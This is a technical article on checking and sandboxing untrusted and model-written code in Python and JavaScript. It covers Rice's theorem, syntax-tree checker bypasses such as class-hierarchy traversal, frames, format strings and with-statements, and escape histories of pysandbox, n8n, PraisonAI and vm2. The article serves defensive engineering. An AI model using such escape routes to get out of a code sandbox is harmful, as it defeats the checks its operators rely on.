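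Stinner also said that the proposal explicitly excludes sandboxes. That is a little too strong, since Dower accepts that hooks can provide "some level of sandboxing" by preventing operations. But both agree that hooks shouldn't be relied on as a sandbox, and the Python documentation now warns that hooks added from Python are unsuitable for one because malicious code can easily disable or bypass them. Code can't remove the hook in the example, but, as with a replaced `__import__`, it can reach the hook through introspection and alter the data the hook relies on.

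An embedding program can install hooks from C before Python starts, so ordinary Python code cannot reach them. However, a compiled function called through a native interface such as `ctypes` can still open a file without raising the event for opening files. To prevent this, the hook would have to refuse the earlier events for loading the library and looking up the function.

A host that already runs the code in a restricted process can use hooks to record what the code tries to do. If code meant to sum a table of sales tries to load a native library, that is worth an alert, even if the attempt fails.

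## Why the syntax tree does not show what a program will do

A theorem shows that no checker for a general-purpose language such as Python can accept every harmless program and reject every harmful one, even with unlimited time to examine the syntax tree. But most published bypasses work because the developer overlooked one of the language's ways of doing something the check forbids.

### Rice's theorem

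No function `deletes_files(program)` can give the right answer for every program. If one could, a developer could use it to find out whether any other program ever finishes. The developer would write a new program that simulates the other one and deletes a file only if the simulation ends, then run `deletes_files` on the new program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can predict whether every program finishes, because a program could run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

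Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem covers almost anything a host would like to know, such as whether a program reads a password or connects to the network. It does not cover properties of the program's text. A checker can always decide, for example, whether a program contains an `Import` node.

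Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that looks like this in Python:

```python
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n += 2
os.remove("ledger.txt")
```

The last line runs only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found none below four quintillion, but nobody has proved the conjecture. Proving this program harmless would therefore prove the conjecture. Running the program can show that it is harmful, if the file disappears, but can't show that it is harmless, because a file that is still there after a year could be deleted later.

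A time limit makes the question answerable. If the host stops every program after a million steps, running a program in isolation for that many steps shows what it does within the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct check must take roughly that long on some programs, so a faster check must sometimes be wrong or give no answer. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

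He built such programs for eight checkers, with eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran each program for the full limit was ever right. Another checker searched the code for the forbidden operation. It was wrong all eight times because it refused programs that contained the operation but, once refused, never performed it.

Random programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them for a simple simulated machine. About 1.6% performed the forbidden operation, and a 128-step test was long enough to catch every one of those whose behaviour he could establish. These rates don't carry over to real Python programs, which are not random instructions, but the contrast resembles the one between a model's mistakes and a hostile author's code.

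### Conservative checking and allowlists

A checker is *sound* if it never permits a harmful program and *complete* if it never refuses a harmless one. By Rice's theorem, no checker that always gives an answer can be both when harm is defined by a program's behaviour and the language is Turing-complete. A sound checker must therefore refuse some harmless programs, and is called *conservative*.

Programmers who use a language that checks types before running a program accept that it will reject some harmless programs. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on the costs and benefits of formal verification, gives the example `fun x -> x x`, a function that applies its argument to itself. The usual type systems reject this harmless function because they cannot give it a type.

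Other tools err in the opposite direction, by reporting flaws that don't exist. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) distinguishes these from tools that miss real flaws, and warns that the first kind can produce so many false alarms that a developer overlooks a real one. This is a serious problem for a scanner, because a person has to read its alarms. It is less serious for a filter that refuses code automatically, although users still can't run the programs it wrongly refuses.

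The checker for invoice formulas tests only whether every node is on its list. This is a property of the text, and the checker always gives the correct result. The developer then has to argue that no formula built from the listed nodes can open a file. The list excludes names, calls and attributes, so no formula has a way to open one, and the argument covers all formulas at once. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent such an argument, because the developer doesn't have to classify every Python program.

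Pérez-Acle's general condition is that the allowlist must accept every program the host is required to run and reject every harmful one, but may accept or reject any other harmless program. A strict allowlist can therefore reject every harmful program, though for a general-purpose language it will always reject some harmless ones too.

Rice's theorem explains why a check wrongly refuses some safe programs, but it doesn't make bypasses unavoidable. A successful bypass means the check was unsound, usually because the developer misunderstood the permitted constructs. Such mistakes are easy to make in Python and JavaScript, and they follow a few patterns.

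### The same act in another form

A check usually inspects the node types where its author expects the forbidden operation, but most languages have several ways to write the same operation. *STELP* (2026), which describes a system for running model-written Python, lists a rule against `while True`. A loop that begins `while 2 > 1:` also runs forever, but its condition is a `Compare` node, so a check that looks only for the constant `True` would miss it.

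Forbidding `While` nodes altogether is stricter but still does not rule out endless loops. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines and whose programs may not contain such nodes. But if the builtins `iter` and `int` are available, this line never finishes:

```python
for n in iter(int, 1): pass
```

`iter(int, 1)` calls `int` repeatedly until it returns 1, but `int()` always returns 0, so the loop never ends. DrugClaw also has a time limit, which stops the loop however it is written.

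n8n had a much more serious gap of this kind in its expressions, the short pieces of JavaScript that users type into the fields of a workflow. Nathan Nehorai, a security researcher at the software company JFrog, describes it in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* (2026). In JavaScript, a function has a property called `constructor` that leads to `Function`, which turns a string into running code. n8n's check therefore refused `constructor` when it followed a dot or stood in square brackets, both of which appear in the tree as a `MemberExpression` node. A separate text search looked for `.constructor`. Both rules assumed that code reads a property only in one of these forms, and that a name standing alone is a variable.

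JavaScript's `with` statement breaks this assumption:

```javascript
with (Math) {
  area = PI * r * r;
}
```

`PI` is a property of `Math` here, but the tree shows it as a plain `Identifier` node, just like the variable `r`. The engine distinguishes the property from the variable only when it runs the code and checks the object's properties. JavaScript's documentation has long discouraged `with`, but n8n's parser still accepted it and no rule rejected it.

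The flaw, CVE-2026-1470, has a severity score of 9.9. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1470 Detail*, it let a logged-in user run code with all the privileges of the n8n process. It affected both n8n's cloud service and self-hosted installations, and was fixed in versions 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.1. SC World's *Two n8n sandbox escape vulnerabilities allow RCE* notes that n8n had patched another 9.9 flaw in the same expression engine the month before.

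An allowlist of node types would have rejected `with` unless someone had added it, and few people would have, because hardly any modern JavaScript uses it. Rejecting the name `constructor` in every position would have been a weaker fix, because `with` also lets any other property appear as a bare name.

### Objects that the code never names

Checks often look for names such as `os` and `open`. But Python runs code on objects, and an object can be available to a program that never mentions its name. One common route is *class-hierarchy traversal*, which starts from the fact that every class knows its relatives:

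```python
>>> bool.__mro__
(<class 'bool'>, <class 'int'>, <class 'object'>)
```

`__mro__` lists a class and everything it inherits from, always ending with `object`. `__subclasses__()` lists the classes that inherit directly from a given class. A program can therefore start from any value, such as the number 2, go up to `object`, and come down to classes that libraries have defined elsewhere in the process. The methods of those classes hold references to the global names of their modules, which may include `os`. The program's text contains no import, builtin or module name. Grist's third escape used this kind of route.

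Restricted code can also escape through *frames*, Python's records of function calls in progress. Each frame holds the function's variables and a reference to the caller's frame, so a chain of frames can lead from the restricted code to the host's own functions. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/RestrictedPython package* describes such a flaw in RestrictedPython, which permitted generators but did not check access to the frames they expose.

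A more thorough analysis could try to work out what each expression refers to. But the paper on vulnerability-guided hardening cites a theorem by Landi that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether two pointers ever refer to the same place in memory. In Python terms, a checker cannot always determine whether the variable `x` will refer to the `os` module.

Filters usually refuse attributes whose names begin with an underscore, and names that lead to frames and code objects. Refusing only names with double underscores is not enough, because a generator's frame is in `gi_frame`. *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a system where a language model writes functions to analyse nucleotide sequences. It gives a rule against double underscores but mentions none for frames.

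DrugClaw puts a proxy in front of the object that its programs use to look up data, and the proxy refuses `__class__`, `__globals__`, `__subclasses__` and similar names. The guard is sensible but protects only that object. DrugClaw's programs may also import `json`, and from there they can reach `sys` through module names that contain no underscores. An allowlist of attributes for every object would block both the underscore names on other objects and the path from `json` to `sys`.

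### Names assembled at run time

This line reads `order.total`, but the tree contains neither the attribute nor its full name:

```python
getattr(order, "to" + "tal")
```

A checker could join the two strings itself, but the name might also come from a file, a calculation or the user's data, and Rice's theorem rules out a method that always predicts the result. The rule therefore has to apply to the functions that turn strings into names rather than to the strings. In Python, these include `getattr`, `setattr`, `vars`, `globals` and `__import__`, as well as `eval`, `exec` and `compile`, which accept whole programs as strings.

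*STELP* compares its system with CodeShield, another tool for checking model-written code. Both detect `eval(user_input)`, but only STELP detects `exec(f"import {class_name}")`, which sets the module's name only when the program runs. STELP rejects every direct call to `exec`, whatever the module's name turns out to be.

A rule that bans a function must cover every mention of it, not only calls. After `run = eval`, the line `run("2 + 2")` calls `eval` under a name that no list of banned functions contains. SeqMaestro prevents this by rejecting any reference to `eval`, `exec`, `compile`, `open` or `getattr`. If programs need `getattr`, the host can supply a guarded version.

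### Permitted functions that do the lookup

A program can also have a permitted function look up an attribute for it. The format string `"{0.real}"`, which defeated RestrictedPython's guards, is one example. Python's `operator` module, which looks harmless because most of its functions are arithmetic, contains another:

```python
operator.attrgetter("real")(2)
```

This returns 2, the real part of the number, although the tree contains no attribute called `real`. In pandas, `table.query("price > 2")` evaluates a whole expression that the tree shows only as a constant string.

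The developer has to read the documentation of each permitted function and find any string argument that the function treats as a name or an expression. The checker can then refuse the function, or the host can wrap it so that a guard inspects the string. Neither protects against a function whose lookups the developer missed, which is a strong reason to permit few functions.

A checker can refuse the string methods `format` and `format_map` and permit f-strings instead. In the f-string `f"{order.total}"`, the parser treats the part in curly brackets as code, so the tree contains an ordinary `Attribute` node for `total` and the usual rules apply.

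### Errors that carry objects

Python 3.10 gained better error messages. According to Python's release notes, a program that misspells `collections.namedtuple` as `namedtoplo` now gets the message "Did you mean: namedtuple?" The suggestion comes from the names in the object that the program tried to use. The same version added the `obj` field of `AttributeError`, through which RestrictedPython leaked objects. This harmless example prints 2:

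```python
try:
    (2).total
except AttributeError as error:
    print(error.obj)
```

The program already had the number, so it gained nothing, but an error raised inside a library can give away more.

n8n's check on Python code did not take account of this field. By default it permitted no imports and removed 22 builtins, including `getattr`, `type`, `vars` and `object`, and it had rules for `Import`, `Call` and `Attribute` nodes. Nehorai found that format strings could still look at internal objects, and he used one to print the check's own settings. Formatting alone returns only text, though, and code can't call a function that it has only as text. The check was safe from more than a leak of information only if nothing else could return the objects themselves.

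Since Python 3.10, an `AttributeError` can hold the object whose attribute lookup failed, in a field called `obj`. Neither string formatting nor this field was enough for an escape, but together they replaced the `getattr` that n8n had removed. NVD's *CVE-2026-0863 Detail* says that a user with basic permissions could exploit the flaw to run unrestricted Python. The flaw has a severity score of 8.5 and endangers the whole installation only in n8n's internal mode. It is fixed in versions 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2.

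Errors also carry a *traceback*, the record of where they occurred, which gives access to frames. A strict rule forbids the `as` part of an `except` clause, so that code can respond to an error without holding the error object. The host must also close other ways to get the object, such as a class whose `__exit__` method receives it. A milder rule lets code hold the object but read only the attributes on an approved list. That works only if formatting is restricted too, because a format string could read the forbidden attributes.

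### Text that the parser and the interpreter read differently

A check relies on the program it parsed being the program that will run. This can fail, for example, when Python converts unusual letters in names. *PEP 672* (Viktorin, 2021), a guide to the security problems of Unicode in Python, gives the example of `xⁿ` with a superscript letter, which becomes plain `xn` in the tree.

A third-party parser may leave such names unconverted. The developers of Ruff, a code checker with its own Python parser, had to add the conversion themselves. Without it, a denylist would fail to match the unconverted spelling to `open`, although Python would later run `open`. An allowlist would reject the unconverted spelling.

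Python doesn't convert strings that a program uses as names. If a module's name contains the single character "ﬁ", an `import` statement searches for the name with the separate letters "fi", while `importlib.import_module()` searches for the name exactly as written. A guard that converts a string before checking it should therefore pass on the converted string, not the original.

A file's encoding can change what code Python runs. A comment in the first two lines of a Python file can declare how to decode its bytes. Viktorin shows that with the encoding `unicode_escape`, the six characters `\u0027` become a quotation mark before Python parses the file. Text that seems to be inside a quoted string can then end the string and continue as code. `ast.parse` ignores the declaration if it receives text that is already decoded. A host that reads a file as UTF-8, checks the text and then tells Python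 to run the original file may therefore run a different program from the one it checked.

Compiling the checked tree, as SeqMaestro and the formula checker do, removes the danger. If the host has to pass on a file, it should decode the source once, check the decoded text, and write that text to a new UTF-8 file without the original encoding declaration.

### New versions of the language

RestrictedPython's developers knew that a new version of Python could weaken their rules, so they reviewed the list of changes in Python 3.10 before supporting it in November 2021. According to the project's history, the review "did not reveal any changes which require actions". The developers effectively reversed that judgement in September 2024, when they closed the leak through `AttributeError.obj`. n8n's separate check still had the same gap more than 15 months later.

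The new field was easy for the reviewers to miss because it added no syntax, its name has no underscore, and its evident purpose was to improve error messages. Checking a release only for new node types will not reveal such a change, so reviewers should also check for new attributes on existing objects and new arguments to permitted functions.

Sometimes the new route is a bug in the interpreter. RestrictedPython withdrew `except*` because CPython had a *type confusion* bug in this feature from version 3.11 until 3.13.2, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-22153 Detail*. Type confusion means that the interpreter could treat an object as if it were of another type. A developer could not have found the bug by asking what `except*` is supposed to do. Permitting fewer features limits how much of the interpreter hostile code can use, including parts with bugs that nobody has found yet.

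A filter should run only on reviewed language versions and refuse new syntax until somebody has reviewed it. For changes outside the grammar, reading the release notes is not enough. The developer also needs tests that try known bypasses on the new version.

### What the rules cost ordinary programs

Every one of these rules refuses some code that honest authors write.

| Rule | Ordinary code that it refuses | Possible substitute |
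|---|---|---|
| Permit only reviewed node types | Recent syntax, such as template strings | An older form |
| Refuse attributes that begin with an underscore | `type(value).__name__` in a log message; `_replace`, a documented method of named tuples | A function that the host supplies |
| Refuse `getattr` and similar builtins | Choosing a method by a name in a settings file | A dictionary of permitted functions |
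| Refuse `format` as an attribute | Message templates from a file; the `format` attribute of a Pillow image, which holds values such as "PNG" | F-strings for messages; a host function for images |
| Refuse error objects | `except ValueError as error: print(error)` | A fixed message |
| Accept only UTF-8 | Old source files in other encodings | Converting the file |
| Run only on a reviewed version of Python | Programs that need a newer version | None until the review |

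The effect of such rules depends heavily on the task. DrugClaw's programs may import only `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`, and may not contain `while` loops, classes, `lambda` functions or `with` blocks. Despite these strict rules, the check refused fewer than 1% of the programs that the model wrote, probably because they only have to query a source and process the result. When the check does refuse a program, the agent sends the original question straight to its data source, so the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

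A general data-analysis tool would lose more functionality to these restrictions. Mukherjee and Tanjim had to relax their denylist for mathematics. n8n removes 22 builtins, including `__build_class__`, which Python calls for every `class` statement, so even a program that defines a simple class to hold an address will fail.

Pérez-Acle measured how the share of safe programs refused by a very crude rule grows with program size. He examined every possible machine of a simple kind with three, four and five states, and admitted only those that did not contain the forbidden operation. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. The safe machines it refused contained the operation but never performed it. A rule for a different requirement, that a machine must not reveal a secret, admitted only machines that published nothing, and the share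 of safe machines it admitted fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. These percentages don't transfer to Python programs, which are not tiny machines. But a longer program has more places for a forbidden construct that would do no harm, so a developer who tests a filter only on short scripts will probably underestimate how often it refuses safe programs.

When a check refuses code written by a model, the model can often rewrite it. In one example from *STELP*, the system blocked a call to a double-underscore method and returned an explanation. Llama 3.3 70B then rewrote the code without the call, keeping the original logic. This takes another request to the model, and one example is little evidence of how often the repair works. SeqMaestro discards refused functions and counts them, so its users can see when a prompt starts producing code that the check won't accept. According to the SeqMaestro paper,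 its measures prevent only accidental or casual misuse, and stopping a patient adversary requires isolating the process.

A less obvious drawback of staying on a reviewed version of Python is that it delays bug fixes. A host that stayed on Python 3.13.1 while the next release awaited review would have kept the type confusion bug that 3.13.2 fixed. The developer therefore needs to review security releases within days, even if other upgrades can wait for months.

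## Testing a restriction and patching what the tests find

A developer who installs Python security releases within days needs a quick way to find out whether a restriction still works afterwards. Automated tests can do most of this, but they have to measure what the test code achieved as well as whether the check refused it.

### A test for each promise

Nobody can test the statement "the code is safe". For a host that runs model-written code on a copy of a sales table, a testable policy might be:

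- The code cannot read any file other than the table.
- The code cannot obtain the database password.
- The code cannot open a network connection.
- The code stops within 60 seconds.

To test the first two, the developer can put one random word in a file next to the table and another in place of the password. After running each test program, the developer searches everything that comes back, including error messages, for those words. Code running in pysandbox, a sandbox for Python, once read files through an error message, and a test that checked only the program's result would have missed it.

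vm2, a library that restricts JavaScript, made at least one promise that its tests evidently did not cover. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package*, its documentation said that the library cleaned the `cause` field of error objects before restricted code could read it. The library did no such thing, and code could escape through the field.

Each promise needs several tests, because a check that blocks one form of an operation can miss another. These four programs all try to find out the class of the number 2:

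```python
FORMS = {
    "dot": "x = (2).__class__",
    "assembled name": "x = getattr(2, '__cla' + 'ss__')",
    "format string": "x = '{0.__class__}'.format(2)",
    "match pattern": "match 2:\n    case int(__class__=x): pass",
}

for form, source in FORMS.items():
    exec(source)
    try:
        run(source)
    except Refused:
        continue
    print("Not refused:", form)
```

Here `run` is the host's function for running restricted code, and it raises `Refused` when a check or guard stops the program. The `exec` line first runs the program without restrictions. If the program contains a typo, `exec` raises an exception, so the developer won't mistake a broken test for a successful refusal.

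When somebody reports a bypass, the developer should add to the test suite the shortest harmless program that reproduces it, then try other ways of performing the same operation. The suite also needs a few hundred legitimate programs that must still run, since a checker that refused everything would pass all the other tests.

Tests must cover every path by which code reaches the interpreter. To save time, vm2 skipped its syntax-tree analysis when the source did not contain `catch`, `import` or `async`. Code without those words could reach an internal variable that held vm2's own security functions, according to GitLab. A test containing `catch` would have missed this flaw because it would have triggered the analysis.

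### Comparing lists and listing objects

Some hosts check code in two places, each with its own copy of the rules. If both copies are Python sets, `first - second` gives the names missing from the second. Using one shared list in both places is better.

The developer should also list what the code can reach from each object it receives. This loop looks for attributes that lead to a module:

```python
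from types import ModuleType

for name, value in namespace.items():
    for attr in dir(value):
        if attr not in BLOCKED and isinstance(getattr(value, attr, None), ModuleType):
            print(f"{name}.{attr}")
```

`namespace` holds everything the host gives the code, including the permitted builtins, and `BLOCKED` lists the attributes the checker forbids. If `namespace` contains `print` and `BLOCKED` lacks `__self__`, the loop prints `print.__self__`, which is the `builtins` module. The loop checks only each value's direct attributes, so the developer should run it again on whatever the permitted attributes return. `dir` also omits some attributes that a class gets from its own type, such as `__subclasses__`, so a fuller version would include `dir(type(value))`.

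Saving these lists makes an upgrade easier to review. A developer who compared a saved list of the attributes of `AttributeError` in Python 3.9 with those in Python 3.10 would have seen the new `obj` field. The developer should also rerun all the tests, even if the release notes suggest that nothing relevant has changed. GitLab's list includes two vm2 escapes that affect Node.js 26. One arose because the new version's JavaScript engine no longer detected that vm2 had replaced two of its functions, so a fast path in the engine skipped the replacements.

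A developer who writes both the rules and the tests will probably overlook the same things in both. Outsiders can help if they have the source code, a clear goal such as reading a particular file, and a disposable machine with nothing else of value on it. A language model can also suggest forms of code to try. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* reports an escape that the company's researchers found with their own AI tools. The vulnerable configuration came from the first example in vm2's README.

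### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer runs 300 programs chosen at random from those the host will receive, and none escapes. If a fraction *p* of all such programs can escape, the chance of seeing no escapes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is lower still for any higher *p*. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

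For a host that runs 10,000 programs a day, an escape rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100 escapes daily. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts with no escapes. The attempts would also have to be independent, and 300 small variations on the same call to `getattr` are closer to a single attempt.

For a well-meaning model, the calculation is meaningful if the developer draws the sample from programs the model normally writes. It does not apply to an attacker, who chooses the program. If exactly one in a million possible programs escapes, a random sample of 300 will miss it 99.97% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

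A contest that nobody wins has the same weakness. It shows only that the entrants did not find a bypass in the time they had, and that result depends on how many took part, how skilled they were and what they stood to gain.

### Three years of pysandbox

pysandbox began with a challenge by a developer known as Tav. In February 2009, Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, told the other core developers about Tav's wish to revive Python's old restricted mode. Tav believed that only a few attributes leaked anything, and offered a six-line patch that blocked them. In the discussion that van Rossum (2009) started, the core developer Benjamin Peterson doubted whether such a patch could last, because changes to the language would "surely introduce new subtle ways to circumvent the guard".

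Tav then wrote a sandbox called `safelite.py` and challenged the core developers to break it, which they quickly did. Victor Stinner still thought the idea was promising and built pysandbox on it. He later described audit-hook sandboxes as a game of whack-a-mole. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) dates Tav's sandbox to 2010, but the mailing-list discussion shows that the proposal dates from 2009.

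In *Challenge*, Stinner (2010) called a completely foolproof sandbox inside the Python process "just impossible". He thought protecting files and other operating system resources required a barrier outside the process. Such a barrier can't protect Python objects from other code in the same process, so he intended pysandbox mainly to do that.

He released version 1.0 in June 2010. A chat bot on a French Python channel used it to run code that people typed in, and most of them were trying to break it.

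The first hole, found three months later, let code change the dictionary of builtins and so replace pysandbox's own guard functions. Stinner wanted to use a read-only type for this dictionary, but CPython required an ordinary one. He therefore blocked common ways of changing any dictionary, including `del d[key]`. Soon afterwards, somebody found that the dictionary's `__init__` method could also change it, so Stinner blocked that too.

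Seven months later, Stinner made another round of repairs. He removed the time limit because it could not interrupt long calculations in compiled code. He blocked the attribute `__bases__` because code could use it to crash the interpreter, but had to permit it again on Python 2.5 because of a different bug in that version. He also blocked access to the default values of functions, although nobody had found a way to escape through them.

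In autumn 2013, a security contest included pysandbox, and participants found two holes in it in less than a day. The first was in `compile`, which turns text into code. When Python meets a syntax error, it prints the offending line from the source file. Sandboxed code could choose which file Python took the line from, and so read any file on the disk one line at a time. The second hole let sandboxed code obtain a traceback without catching an error, and from there reach the frames and global names of the trusted program. Pysandbox had therefore failed at both of the jobs that Stinner had distinguished in 2010, protecting files and protecting Python objects.

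Version 1.5.1 closed both holes. Stinner also began a redesign that ran the code in a child process, where he could enforce an effective time limit and a crash would not stop the host. But in November 2013 he declared the project "broken by design", for two reasons.

One was that he could not make it secure. He would have had to review effectively the whole core of CPython. Two of its directories contained more than 126,000 lines of C, and a single mistake anywhere in them could allow an escape. He regarded the `compile` hole as proof that nobody can put a sandbox inside CPython. One hole cannot prove that, but it does show how hard the job is, because he had blocked the functions that open files and a feature for printing helpful error messages still opened them.

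The other reason was that the repairs had left pysandbox, in Stinner's view, with no practical use for anything more complex than `1+(2*3)`. Ordinary programs delete items from dictionaries all the time, and pysandbox blocked this. Developers could not turn off individual protections because the sandbox needed them all. Companies had asked Stinner about using pysandbox in production, and he now advised running the whole Python process inside an external sandbox.

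### Four escapes from PraisonAI

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for building teams of agents. Its function `execute_code` runs Python written by a user or a model. By default, it starts a separate process with a reduced set of builtins and checks the syntax tree there. The process keeps the permissions of the user who started it, so code that passes the check can run any command that user can. Advisories from 2026 describe four escapes, which the table lists in the order they were fixed. The framework's two packages, PraisonAI and praisonaiagents, have separate version numbers.

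| CVE | Published in 2026 | What the restriction missed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34938 | By 29 May | A custom type of string that gives a false answer about its first character | praisonaiagents 1.5.90 |
| CVE-2026-39888 | 8 April | Attributes of errors and frames, which were missing from a list of 11 names but mostly present in a longer one | praisonaiagents 1.5.115 |
| CVE-2026-40158 | 10 April | An attribute name passed as a string to a built-in lookup method | PraisonAI 4.5.128 |
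| CVE-2026-47392 | 29 May | The attribute `__self__`, which was missing from the longer list too | praisonaiagents 1.6.40 |

According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-34938*, the first escape got past PraisonAI's replacement for `getattr` by using a string type with its own `startswith` method, which an exact type check would have prevented.

The second came from a duplicate list. PraisonAI ran code in a child process by default, but it could also run code directly in the host's process. The check for the direct mode blocked more than 30 attribute names, while the check for the child process used a separate list of only 11, written into the script that PraisonAI generated for it. NVD's *CVE-2026-39888 Detail* names four attributes missing from the shorter list that code could use together to get from a caught error to the full set of builtins.

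OSV's *PYSEC-2026-486* (2026) reproduces both lists. The longer one has 35 names, including all 11 in the short one, so subtracting the short list from it would have revealed the 24 missing names. The advisory states that the longer list contains all four of the attributes, but the list it prints lacks `f_back`. The suggested replacement also omits it. The omission did not reopen this route, since the list blocked the other three attributes, but it shows how easily people misread such lists.

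The third escape affected the direct mode, which has the longer list. Tenable's *CVE-2026-40158* explains that the filter checked only `Attribute` nodes, so it missed a forbidden name that code passed as a string. Mend.io's *CVE-2026-40158* (2026) dates this advisory to 10 April, two days after the previous one.

The fourth came seven weeks later and worked despite the patches for the other three, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-47392* (2026). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-463* (2026) describes four gaps behind it. The list of attributes lacked `__self__`. The list of forbidden calls lacked `vars`, and the check recognised a forbidden call only if the code used the function's bare name. The search for forbidden names inside strings missed names that the code assembled from pieces. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47392*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, confirms which version has the fix.

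The developers could have blocked this route in April. The OSV advisory on the second escape had recommended a shared list and also refusing every attribute that begins with an underscore, which would have blocked `__self__`. But version 1.6.37 still checked each attribute against a list of specific names. The loop that looks for modules would also have found `print.__self__` on its first run.

There seem to be no published escapes from `execute_code` since then, but PraisonAI's developers have made similar mistakes elsewhere. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Praisonaiagents package* describes a fix that checked the names of database tables in one storage module and left nine similar modules unchanged. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2905* lists three successive fixes for code that loaded Python files without checking them. Each fix covered some of the places where this happened, and a fourth report described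 two more. After fixing a hole, a developer should search the whole program for the same mistake before publishing the patch.

### rexec and the 2016 challenge

Python's developers had faced this problem much earlier with `rexec`, a restricted-execution module. It ran code with a reduced set of builtins, and the interpreter blocked that code's access to certain attributes. The developers withdrew the module after redesigning Python's classes, because the new classes, introduced in Python 2.2 in 2001, had attributes that the old rules did not cover. Python 3 does not include it. In the 2009 discussion, van Rossum said security based on classes had not worked well, though he thought an approach based on functions might. He encouraged Tav to try it on Google's App Engine, whose own outer defences would limit the damage if somebody broke out.

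In April 2016, Jon Ribbens asked Python's developers to break a new sandbox. It replaced `getattr` and checked attribute names in the syntax tree. Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, soon got around both by using a standard library function that copied attributes from one object to another with the real `getattr`, a call Ribbens's code could not intercept. Stinner also pointed out that any access to an object's dictionary would let code fetch attributes as ordinary items.

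Stinner again argued that the code behind a small sandbox is enormous, with about 20,000 lines of C for Python's string type alone. D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, replied that Ribbens did not need to review those lines. Strings have 44 public methods, and a method such as `isdigit` returns true or false whatever happens inside it. Ribbens could examine each method, permit those that return harmless values and block the rest. D'Aprano accepted that a bug in the C code might still crash the program or worse.

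This is a good argument for an allowlist of methods, and checking those methods is much less work than reading 20,000 lines. But a method can also expose objects through the errors it raises. The string method `format` returns only text, so it might pass D'Aprano's test, yet its errors later helped code escape from n8n. Nobody auditing the methods in 2016 could have anticipated the change in Python 3.10 that made this possible, so someone would have had to repeat the audit for the new version. CPython did not adopt Ribbens's design and still has no restricted mode.

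### Java's Security Manager

Java had much more support for restricting code than Python did. Its Security Manager dates from the first version of the language, when web pages commonly contained small Java programs called applets. Before opening a file or a network connection, Java's standard library called the Security Manager to check whether the operation was allowed. In later versions, the Security Manager checked every function in the current chain of calls, so untrusted code could not normally gain a permission by calling a trusted function.

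The library sometimes needed to do things its caller was not allowed to do, such as reading a font file to display text. It could then declare that only its own permissions mattered. Every declaration was a possible security hole, because a trusted function that did slightly too much for its caller gave the caller the library's permissions. Attackers repeatedly escaped from applets, most notoriously in 2012 and 2013.

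Browsers later stopped running applets, and few server programs used the Security Manager. Java's developers decided that maintaining its permission checks throughout the library was no longer worth the effort. They deprecated it in Java 17, in 2021, and permanently disabled it in Java 24, in March 2025. A program that depends on it must stay on an older version of Java or, preferably, use isolation outside the process.

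### vm2 ends and starts again

vm2 runs untrusted JavaScript in the same Node.js process as the host. It puts a *proxy*, an object that intercepts every operation on another object, wherever code on one side receives an object from the other. The proxies are meant to stop the code from reaching the host's real objects.

In July 2023, vm2's maintainer, Patrik Simek, gave up on the library. He told users that he faced an escape "so complicated that fixing it seems impossible", and recommended another library, isolated-vm. He revived vm2 in late 2025, but The Hacker News' *Critical vm2 Node.js Flaw Allows Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) reports a new escape in January 2026. The flaw involved *promises*, JavaScript objects that stand for results not yet available. vm2 guarded its own kind of promise but did not fully guard the kind that asynchronous functions return.

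In May, researchers disclosed a dozen more flaws, with severity scores from 9.1 to 10, according to The Hacker News' *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026). One bypassed a patch from 2023. Simek spread the fixes over several releases, ending with 3.11.2.

One of the twelve took several attempts to fix. An option called `nesting` lets restricted code load vm2 itself and create further sandboxes. Sinha (2026), in *vm2*, reported that the code could then choose the inner sandbox's settings and give itself permission to run commands, even if the host had set `require` to `false` to forbid all modules. Version 3.11.1 does not start with that combination of settings. According to GitLab's list, a host that leaves out `require` has the same problem, because that version's test checked only for `false`. A later version of the test missed an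 empty list.

GitLab lists more than 40 advisories for vm2 in 2026, and describes at least eight of them as bypasses of earlier fixes or gaps that those fixes left. One report links to four earlier ones that used the same route from restricted code to the host's objects. Simek had closed each escape separately, but the shared route still worked. The latest fix on the list, in version 3.12.1, concerns a denylist of dangerous modules that blocked several modules able to start programs but omitted `child_process`, which Node.js provides for that purpose.

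vm2 is still maintained, and its README is frank about its limits. It warns that "new bypasses will likely be discovered in the future", and tells users not to make vm2 their only line of defence. GitLab advises against using it for truly untrusted code at all.

### Whether patches raise the attacker's cost

In his reply to Stinner, D'Aprano gave the usual defence of patching. Somebody finds a hole, the developer fixes it, somebody finds another, and "that's how security works". He thought it unfair to expect more of Ribbens than of Apple or Linux's developers, whose products also have exploitable bugs. On this view, the easy holes are found first, and each fix makes the next hole harder for an attacker to find.

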